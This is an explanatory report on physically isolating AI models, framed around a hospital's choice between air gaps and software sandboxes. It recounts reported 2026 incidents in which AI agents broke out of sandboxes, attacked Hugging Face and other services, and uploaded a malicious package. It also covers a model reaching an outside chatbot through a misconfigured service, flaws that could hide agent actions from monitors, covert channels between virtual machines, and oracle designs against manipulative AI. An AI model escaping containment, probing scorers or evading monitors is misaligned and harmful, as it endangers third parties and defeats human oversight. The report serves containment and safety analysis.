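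RAND applies this approach from the general concept down to the circuits, and gives each component as few features as possible. Fewer features mean fewer flaws and less for engineers to prove. The software is fixed, so neither an attacker nor an employee can easily slip in a change.

Deciding what such a building needs takes expertise. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes using a safety engineering method to plan an AI data center that could withstand attacks by a nation-state. The method helped turn security goals and assumptions into concrete plans, but refining those plans accurately required subject-matter experts. A hospital could benefit from starting with the losses it wants to avoid, as this method does, but it would probably have to hire the experts.

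RAND's stated concerns are theft, manipulation and misuse by sophisticated adversaries, so the design mainly guards against outsiders, though parts of it would also restrain the model.

| Part of the design | Against an outside attacker | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Limits what a break-in exposes | Limits what the model can reach if it escapes its own part |
| Diode pointing inward | Lets data in without letting weights out | Gives the model no way to reply along that line |
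| Diode pointing outward | Lets answers out without letting commands in | Little help, since anything the model writes can leave |
| Formally verified protocols | Remove the flaws that the proof covers | The same, which matters if the model is good at finding flaws |
| Fixed software | Keeps out malicious updates | Keeps the model from installing tools, but leaves old flaws in place |
| Restricted entry | Keeps out spies and thieves | Little help, unless the model is trying to persuade someone inside |

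Partitioning, the inward diode, the verified protocols and the fixed software restrain the model because they block the same actions no matter who attempts them. But a high security level doesn't mean the model is contained. The TechRadar article points out that RAND's levels concern the theft of weights from a laboratory, not whether a sandbox can hold the agent inside it. A facility could protect its weights perfectly while its model still gave harmful answers to every authorised user.

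RAND considers the design too restrictive for all but a few specialized uses, such as national security. It says operators could build such centers now with proven technology, but it also urges them to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the design as a whole is still unproven. The partitions and diodes are worth copying for the hospital, but it doesn't need custom circuits to protect weights that anyone can download.

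### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI has the opposite problem from RAND's imagined operator, because it wants to keep the models it is training from reaching other people's systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, explains that models in development may not have completed their safety training and that the company deliberately tests them under difficult conditions. OpenAI had paused training in September after a model got out of a supposedly offline environment. It now trains its most capable models, and does most of its testing, without live internet access.

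These models still have to learn to use the web because customers will want them to, so OpenAI built what it calls an offline world. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* describes an internal search index, stored copies of web pages and a message board. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but may communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. A model can search for a paper, open it and follow a link entirely on OpenAI's machines.

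An isolated system relies on several barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the cluster off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* adds identity checks, traffic filters and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity.

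OpenAI says the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", in a passage quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already set the rule in August that one compromised program or service should not, by itself, give a model unauthorised access to the internet. This rule is stricter than Bonn's server needed, because Bonn was worried mainly about careless or malicious software, while OpenAI is worried about a skilled opponent.

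OpenAI's system is still not air-gapped. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges keeping some connections to outside networks so it can run and monitor experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after the summer's incident OpenAI reduced the connections a model might exploit but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its own test agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* notes that researchers still steer their experiments remotely. A hospital room with a real air gap has no such connection to exploit, even if its software is badly configured.

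Each connection has a sensible purpose. Engineers want to know if a machine is overheating, and a login service lets a company cancel a former employee's access everywhere at once. Bonn's optional third zone connects to the hospital's staff directory for the same reason. In an airgapped room, somebody has to walk in to read the temperature, and remember to delete a doctor's account when the doctor leaves. That is manageable for one room, but a large data center may need thousands of these small jobs done by hand, and people will forget some of them.

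OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone. In its November post, the company gives the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as the reason, and says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings. Its August monitoring rules require staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The hospital would find this hard to copy, because alarms from a disconnected system can't reach staff at home. The hospital could run the model only while someone is in the building, or send alarms out through a diode that carries nothing else.

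The hospital could more easily copy the offline world, a large searchable collection of stored pages kept in the room. The model could then search for the papers it needs, so nobody would have to guess them in advance, and staff would need to replace the collection only every few months. The stored pages may still contain errors or malicious instructions, and a larger collection is harder to check. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's account of its own version has had no comprehensive independent audit.

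### The running costs

Human approval and checking cause most of the delay in an airgapped system. At Bonn's speed of about 25 tokens a second, the model writes a 2,000-token answer in 80 seconds, but approving the request may take a day, and the two checkers may need a week. This is acceptable for a drug project that will last years but unworkable for a radiologist with a patient waiting, which is one reason software isolation suits Bonn.

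The hospital has to pay for on-site staff. If a rule requires two trained people, the hospital realistically needs at least three in case one is ill, and they can't work from home on days when someone needs the model. The equipment supplier can't log in to diagnose a fault. The hospital also pays for a server that sits idle while people read, whereas a cloud provider would rent the same processors to other customers.

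OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the burden of stricter isolation at a larger scale, even without an air gap. The August post reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused its frontier models on research machines wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Weeks later, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, then an upcoming model, were still waiting. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though the share varies a lot. OpenAI has also reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

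A real air gap would be a greater burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centers would practically require research teams to live inside them, wherever those are. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained about people who kept telling him to unplug the models. He explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, and that the work depends on many different tools and resources.

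Adler's objection is convincing for training. Researchers adjust an experiment many times a day, and a company whose staff had to move to Iowa would lose some of them to competitors. His point about acting alone is partly about competition, so it would weaken if all the leading companies accepted the same rule. Anthropic did restrict its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than an air gap.

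The objection is weaker for a finished model that only answers questions. It doesn't need daily adjustment, and its users can send written requests without living next to the machines. The hospital's chemist and physician already work in the building. For them, the air gap adds a few salaries, slows the work and means using an older model. Whether it is safer than Bonn's cheaper firewall depends on how often software isolation fails and whether physical isolation has a better record.

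## Has isolation held in practice, and what followed when it failed?

Software isolation failed several times in 2026, at companies that know far more about AI than a hospital does. None of the systems involved was physically isolated, which is almost true by definition, since a model can't reach a website from a machine with no connection. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how software barriers fail, but very weak evidence of how often an air gap would.

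InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes cases at four developers, and OpenAI had a second case in September.

| When (2026) | Developer | What should have kept the model in | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | A software sandbox | The models exploited a software flaw |
| Disclosed in July | Anthropic | A testing partner's environment | Someone left it connected to the internet by mistake |
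| Confirmed in August | Meta | A test environment | A similar mistake |
| Reported by October | Moonshot AI | A sandbox based on a UK government testing framework | The model got around the restrictions |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A training environment with no internet access | The model exploited a configuration error |

Engadget also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI but does not describe how Google had isolated it. If a Google model did reach another organisation's systems, the machine it ran on must have had an outside connection too.

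### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a security test. OpenAI was running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it hadn't released, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to Business Standard, the models ran without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI intended them to stay inside a sandbox. They found a flaw in the software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

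Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The models had also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

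The security writer Bruce Schneier had offered a different motive, that the model stole the test answers because stealing them was easier than solving the problems. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) compares the model to a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way. METR's account probably deserves more weight, since METR studied the agents' reasoning and Schneier was writing soon after the attack. On either account, the agents attacked another company while trying to do well on a test, though nobody had given them that target.

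An air gap would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' motive. It might not have stopped them from communicating with each other, because machines behind the same gap can still share storage or other equipment.

A weaker physical barrier might have been enough. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* quotes a critic, Keirstead, who asked why OpenAI hadn't made outgoing traffic impossible. He described putting a sandbox behind a hardware data diode as standard practice in high-security tests. He said an agent that needed a software package should ask an outside operator, who would place the package where the agent could read but not change it. He would also let another agent do the operator's job, which seems riskier because the first agent might persuade it to do more than fetch a package.

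Keirstead suspected that nobody had monitored the sandbox beyond recording what the models wrote, because proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent got out. He was judging from outside OpenAI, which did not answer The Stack's questions about its monitoring.

### A connection left open

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies, InfoCom reports. The models did not have to break through any barrier to get out of the test environment. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned about the breaches only when Anthropic told them.

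Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may have taken place in environments with no open connection, where a breach was impossible. The share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked someone would be a more useful figure, and it could be much higher. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

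TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a threat hunter at the security company Forescout, explains that in some of the year's incidents, developers had told the models they were inside a simulation while a configuration error left a route to the internet open. A model acting on that description has little reason to hold back, because its task is to attack a simulated company. The article concludes that instructions and safety guardrails can't make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure.

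This is probably the mistake the hospital is most likely to make. It has no team of hackers testing its room, and one contractor with a network cable could connect it. An air gap doesn't rule out this mistake, but it makes it easier to find. A member of staff can check behind the rack for a cable once a week, whereas a wrong setting in a partner's cloud account gives no visible sign.

Moonshot's model Kimi K3, which copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, is open-weight, so it is the kind of model the hospital could download. The hospital can't assume that only the largest American companies' models look for ways around a restriction.

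### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It was working in OpenAI's offline environment of stored web pages. According to Diario TI, the search tool there returned nothing useful. The model tried and failed to reach ordinary search engines, then found a misconfigured network service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

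The task and the damage were much milder than in July. Nobody had asked this model to attack anything. It lacked a piece of information and looked for another way to get it. A medical model could easily do the same if the library carried in for it lacked a case report it was searching for. A model behind a real air gap could not reach an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it shortly afterwards. OpenAI had planned for the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alert, the delay broke the company's 30-minute rule.

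Anthropic had trouble with alerts too. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, quotes the company admitting that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. Alderson comments that "detection is not containment". An alarm only helps if something stops the model while people work out whether the alarm is real, and in September the automatic stop was the part that failed. In the hospital's room, the lack of a network cable would keep the model isolated during those two and a half hours.

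After the escape, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, its second pause in two months. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, were still on hold.

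### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI then had teams of agents, built on those of its models that were best at hacking, look for weaknesses in isolated copies of its infrastructure. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and exchanging information between environments that were supposed to be separate.

OpenAI gave the agents code, configuration details and exact instructions on what to attempt, all of which a model in ordinary training would lack. Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, adds that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. So the tests probably overstate what a model could do if it came upon the same barriers during another task. Testing with well-informed attackers is still sensible, because a barrier that stops them should also stop poorly informed ones.

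The barriers did not hold completely. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source software, which they used to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

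That is a much weaker claim than saying there was no route. It would still be true if a route existed but took great effort, or if an easy route set off an alarm. The claim also depends on the monitors, and there is independent evidence that they had gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

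The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, which suggests that the repairs were working or that the easier flaws had run out. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that these agents missed.

In one experiment, models on separate virtual machines passed invented secrets to each other through the hardware they shared. An air gap around the room would not prevent this. If the hospital wanted to keep two models from coordinating, for example because one was reviewing the other's molecules, it should run them on separate computers rather than in two sandboxes on one server.

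Another finding was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, that could let an attacker run code by sending malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no corrected version until 21 October. A day later, researchers at the security company Imperva reported a working attack on an official copy of other software that included Brotli. A hospital that updates its isolated machines twice a year might keep the faulty version until spring. Nobody could send malicious data to those machines over the internet, but it might arrive on the drive used to bring in new papers.

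OpenAI now uses this kind of testing to help decide whether training may continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be based on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the systems, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

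OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power. In its statement of 23 October, quoted by ETV Bharat, it added testing by large teams of attacking agents to the evidence a safety case must contain. The developer still writes its own case, so it matters a good deal whether anyone outside the company may check it. The hospital's safety case would be much shorter. It could list every way data enters or leaves the room and who last inspected each one.

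### A hardened network falls

OpenAI was repairing a system that had grown up around its research. A network designed for security from the start might do better. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A specialist security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

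Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of this network in every run they completed. AISI had planted no weaknesses and gave the models only the objective. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one.

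AISI attached many caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one important Windows protection was disabled, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

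Specialists built this network and a national security agency helped review it, but it still had a router configuration error that helped the attackers. A hospital's IT department shouldn't expect to avoid such errors more reliably.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack, failed on Zero Energy every time, but its successors beat it within months. Sol's failures suggest that OpenAI's July sandbox was easier to get through than a properly defended network, although the stronger unreleased model may have done the hardest part of the attack. However, the models tested on Zero Energy started on a machine connected to the network they were attacking, and a model behind an air gap would not have that connection.

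People have also compromised physically separated computers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that the computer worm Stuxnet reached such computers on removable media. Other attacks have used signals that hardware gives off unintentionally.

### The October letter

On 13 October 2026, more than 200 AI and cybersecurity researchers published an open letter calling for cyber-capable models to be air-gapped by default. The letter had 406 signatures from 34 countries the next day, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that worries about models breaking out during testing directly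 prompted the letter, according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

The letter makes three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt highly reliable containment, and should start by air-gapping these models.
2. Governments and experts should create an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models outside access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
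3. Organisations should have to report such failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

A cyber-capable model here means one that can find and exploit software flaws. A general model that the hospital uses for chemistry would count if it were also good enough at programming. The air gap is only a starting point, because the signatories expect models to get more outside access once there are agreed methods for providing it safely.

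The letter has no legal force, and the governments that would have to create the body have shown little enthusiasm. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, said the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked with his G7 counterparts in September about a council to assess models, but that is a separate idea. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation.

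The companies had begun cutting connections before the letter appeared. Anthropic restricted live internet access a few days earlier, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. OpenAI had built its offline world by the time of the September escape. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

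Neither change amounts to the air gap described in the letter, since Anthropic only limited internet access and OpenAI kept some outside connections. In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. OpenAI concluded that it needed more layers of protection, though a signatory of the letter could accept the same statement and conclude that full disconnection was needed. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's aims, and more on alignment once customers have access.

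These two answers conflict. A company that wants to watch thousands of machines remotely needs connections to them, and OpenAI's test agents exploited connections of that kind. An air-gapped data center could have its monitors inside the gap, but the people reading the alerts would have to be inside too. The conflict is smaller for the hospital, which has one machine and can switch it off overnight.

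### The argument over isolation by default

The case for the letter starts from how poorly anyone can predict what a model will do. It supports better alignment, but argues that other people's safety shouldn't depend on a model always behaving as its developers intended. It also warns that future incidents will do much more damage to critical infrastructure. If these claims are right, a developer should have to show that a connection is safe before making it, instead of cutting it after an accident.

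Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He blames poor oversight and says many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Arab48, citing Reuters, reported that he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not in themselves evidence of existential danger.

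Much of this is correct. Anthropic's and Meta's cases came from connections that people left open, and a data diode would probably have stopped the July attack. At least one signatory, Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, agrees. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches. He wants a shared record of incidents, like aviation's, so that the whole industry can learn from each accident.

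LeCun's further claim, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is harder to accept. OpenAI asked its agents to attack the targets in a benchmark, and they attacked Hugging Face. It asked another model to use the tools in its environment to identify a blogger, and when those tools failed, the model looked for an outside chatbot. In both cases the AI was pursuing its task, so LeCun is right that a hostile aim isn't needed to explain what happened. But people had not asked for these methods and had set up barriers to prevent them.

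Companies may also fail to reliably prevent failures that are preventable. OpenAI had two escapes about ten weeks apart, the second after it had strengthened its environment. If well-funded laboratories keep making engineering mistakes, it makes sense to choose a precaution that leaves less room for them, such as physically disconnecting the system from the network. LeCun's diagnosis therefore gives some support to the letter's first recommendation, even though he rejects the alarm around it. His diagnosis doesn't support the inference from these incidents to human extinction, but an air gap can be justified without it.

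Another objection is that isolation by one developer does little if everyone else stays connected. Schneier argues that nothing in the July incident was exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and that agents built on other companies' models could do similar things. His subtitle calls attempts at control "futile" and urges governments to turn to defence. Steven Adler is also doubtful about one company air-gapping alone.

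This is a good argument against expecting the letter to make the internet safe. Criminals will not air-gap the models they use for attacks, and Hugging Face would still need strong defences even if OpenAI disconnected every machine it owns. But a developer is also responsible for what its own models do, and isolating them works without anyone else's cooperation. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of that activity may have been trivial, but OpenAI could have prevented a good part of it on its own by disconnecting the machines its agents ran on. Similarly, the hospital can't protect the world from other people's models, but its air gap only has to stop its own model from reaching outside.

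Competition strengthens the objection. In *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, an older LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that whoever has more complete and up-to-date information is likely to win, so isolated systems will lose to connected ones. This is persuasive for elections and wars, where last week's information may be useless, but less so for drug research, where a laboratory test can take longer than bringing a month's papers into the isolated system.

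Another participant replies that an AI trained only for science could be isolated with essentially no loss of performance, and that the risk would fall "to arguably 0". This argument depends on training the system without giving it a detailed picture of human beings. A hospital that downloads a general-purpose model can't meet that condition, because the model has already learned a great deal about people from its training text.

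## What harm can pass through the answers alone?

Even if the hospital's isolation never fails and only signed pages leave the room, the model can still change what happens outside, because people act on those pages. If the chemist makes whatever molecule the model proposes, the model is in effect deciding what the laboratory makes. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the problem that even a perfectly isolated AI can affect the world through its answers.

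An answer can do harm because the model made a mistake or because it was misaligned. A correct answer can do harm too, if the person who asked for it wants to hurt somebody.

A model can be misaligned without hating people. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a system much more powerful than its makers, and without their values, is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Such a system would score better if people gave it more computers or asked it easier questions, and it could use its answers to bring that about. The hospital's model is far weaker, but a precaution that works against the powerful system should also work against the weaker one.

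### Precautions for questioning an oracle

*Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, goes through the precautions one by one and finds most of them weak.

One safeguard is to limit the output. If the AI can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it needs much longer to manipulate anyone. But each extra question gives it another chance to pass a hidden message, and even short answers can steer people's decisions the way the AI prefers. Another safeguard is to reset the AI after every run, which blocks some long-term plans. The hospital's operator does part of this by clearing the model's working files. Armstrong expects limiting what the AI is told to help less, since a very intelligent system could infer a lot from the question itself.

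He has more hope for random testing. The team asks only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. After the AI has answered, the team picks a thousand answers at random and checks them exhaustively. The team waits until then to pick because an AI that knew which answers people would check could behave well on those alone.

The hospital could infer from a thousand clean results that the model's failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but much less so about a model that deliberately gives bad answers only on rare occasions. A model that spoiled one answer in 10,000 would pass the whole test about 90% of the time. The hospital also can't apply the test to the question it cares about most, which is how to design the molecule, because nobody there can do that and that is why it wants the model.

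Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different AIs that can't communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all happened to choose the same lie. This is a reasonable defence against deliberate lies by models with different aims, but it does little about honest errors. *AI Security and Safety*, the US Department of Energy's guidance for research teams that use AI, warns that agreement between two models doesn't establish correctness because they can share the same errors. For example, two open-weight models that learned from the same flawed papers about an enzyme would probably agree about it.

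Armstrong thinks work on the AI's motivation has the most room for progress. One of his ideas is to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. Five years later, he and O'Rourke worked out a reward that would do this.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and would get the highest reward by escaping. They also assume that at least one answer it could print would lead people to release it, so the oracle will print such an answer.

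The team could switch the oracle off for good before anyone reads the page. It would then have no reason to manipulate the reader, but it would have no reason to give a useful answer either. The counterfactual oracle, the first of their two designs, solves this by occasionally hiding an answer and rewarding only the hidden ones. In the hospital it would work like this:

1. The team asks for a number that somebody can measure later, such as the percentage by which compound 17 will reduce the enzyme's activity in a specified laboratory test. Call the true value F and the oracle's answer o.
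2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens with a small probability, perhaps one time in twenty.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the team shuts it down. Only then does anybody read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the laboratory result, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

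The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its best expected score by giving its honest expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose the oracle thinks compound 17 is equally likely to reduce the enzyme's activity by 80% or by 20%. If it answers 50, it is off by 30 either way and expects a penalty of 900. If it answers 80, it expects a penalty of 1,800, because half the time it will be off by 60.

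I_E removes the incentive to manipulate readers. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score when an erasure happens. Nothing a reader does affects that product. The oracle could flatter the chemist, exaggerate compound 17 or plead for its freedom, and it would still get zero whenever she read the page. When an erasure happens, the answer can't influence F because nobody has seen it. So the oracle does best by predicting what F would be if nobody saw its answer, which is why the design is called counterfactual.

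Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden, and people saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on the ones people saw.

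That remaining error is a drawback of the design. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have said 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast makes it come true. It would have been more accurate, but by changing the company's profit. This effect matters for share prices but hardly at all for compound 17, since an enzyme doesn't react to forecasts. Laboratory chemistry therefore suits the counterfactual oracle unusually well.

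The design depends on several assumptions, some of them demanding. The oracle must care only about the reward from the current question. It must also be unable to influence the random device. With squared error it would have a reason to try, because every scored answer earns zero or less, while a read answer earns exactly zero. Finally, it must be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring. Developers can't assume this after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test's scoring program worked.

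The questions must be ones that someone will actually settle. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a medical example. An oracle asked whether a treatment will work gives a useful answer only if people test the treatment whenever that answer is erased. The hospital would sometimes have to pay for a laboratory test without getting the oracle's answer. It also couldn't put the erased question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expected that, it would be predicting what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, which would remove the protection.

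The hospital could use a counterfactual oracle to predict how its own candidates will perform, but not to invent a new molecule safely. To score a hidden molecule, a person or robot would have to make it, so the answer would affect the world even though nobody had read it.

The hospital also can't turn a downloaded model into a counterfactual oracle by announcing the rule. Somebody would have to train a model on this reward, and even then the model might not pursue it. Developers usually train chat models partly on ratings of answers that people have read. Armstrong warned in his earlier paper that such feedback also teaches an AI how useful social engineering can be.

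### An oracle that chooses from a list

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. People write a list of permitted answers, making sure none could lead to the oracle's escape, and the oracle picks one. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow a looser version, in which people estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter, but nobody knows how to make that estimate with confidence.

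In the hospital, the chemist might list 1,024 compounds she can make and ask which will block the enzyme best. The laboratory would test and rank them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward formula for a similar question about shares, which here becomes (1,024 − rank) ÷ 1,023. The oracle gets 1 if its choice comes first and 0 if it comes last. The team then ends the episode before asking anything else.

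This reward has to cover one question at a time, because an oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that were each harmless alone but together led people to a dangerous outcome.

Because people always read the answer, the oracle can also make its own choice turn out to be right. Suppose the laboratory can't afford to test all 1,024 compounds and spends the year improving whichever one the oracle names. That compound will probably end up as the best of the group, however good it was at the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask. They want questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. Where that is impossible, as in choosing a research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results.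 The hospital could test the oracle's compound against a random one from the list, without telling the laboratory staff which is which.

A long answer is still dangerous when it is split between several oracles. Suppose the team trusts only messages of up to 5 bits, enough to choose among 32 answers, but has 1,024 compounds to choose from. It could ask one oracle for the first half of the compound's number and a second oracle for the other half. If nobody can judge the first half alone, the two oracles can each contribute half of a harmful message and both gain from the result. The team avoids this if it can check and reward each half before going on. For example, the chemist could sort the compounds into 32 chemical families of 32. One oracle would choose a family, and the laboratory would test samples from several families. A second oracle would choose a compound from the best-performing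 family only after those tests.

In both designs, safety means preventing the oracle from getting itself released, but that alone doesn't protect a patient from a harmful compound. A reward based on a six-week enzyme test gives the oracle no incentive to deliberately propose a compound that damages the liver after eight months, or to avoid one. The team can include liver damage in the reward, but must then wait eight months to score the answer.

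### The arithmetic of a printed answer

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. An answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers.

| Answer | Possible answers | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of 1,024 compounds | 1,024 | 10 |
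| A ranking of 20 compounds | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 |
| A protein of 300 amino acids | About 2 × 10³⁹⁰ | 1,297 |
| A page of 3,000 plain characters | About 10⁵⁹³³ | 19,700 |

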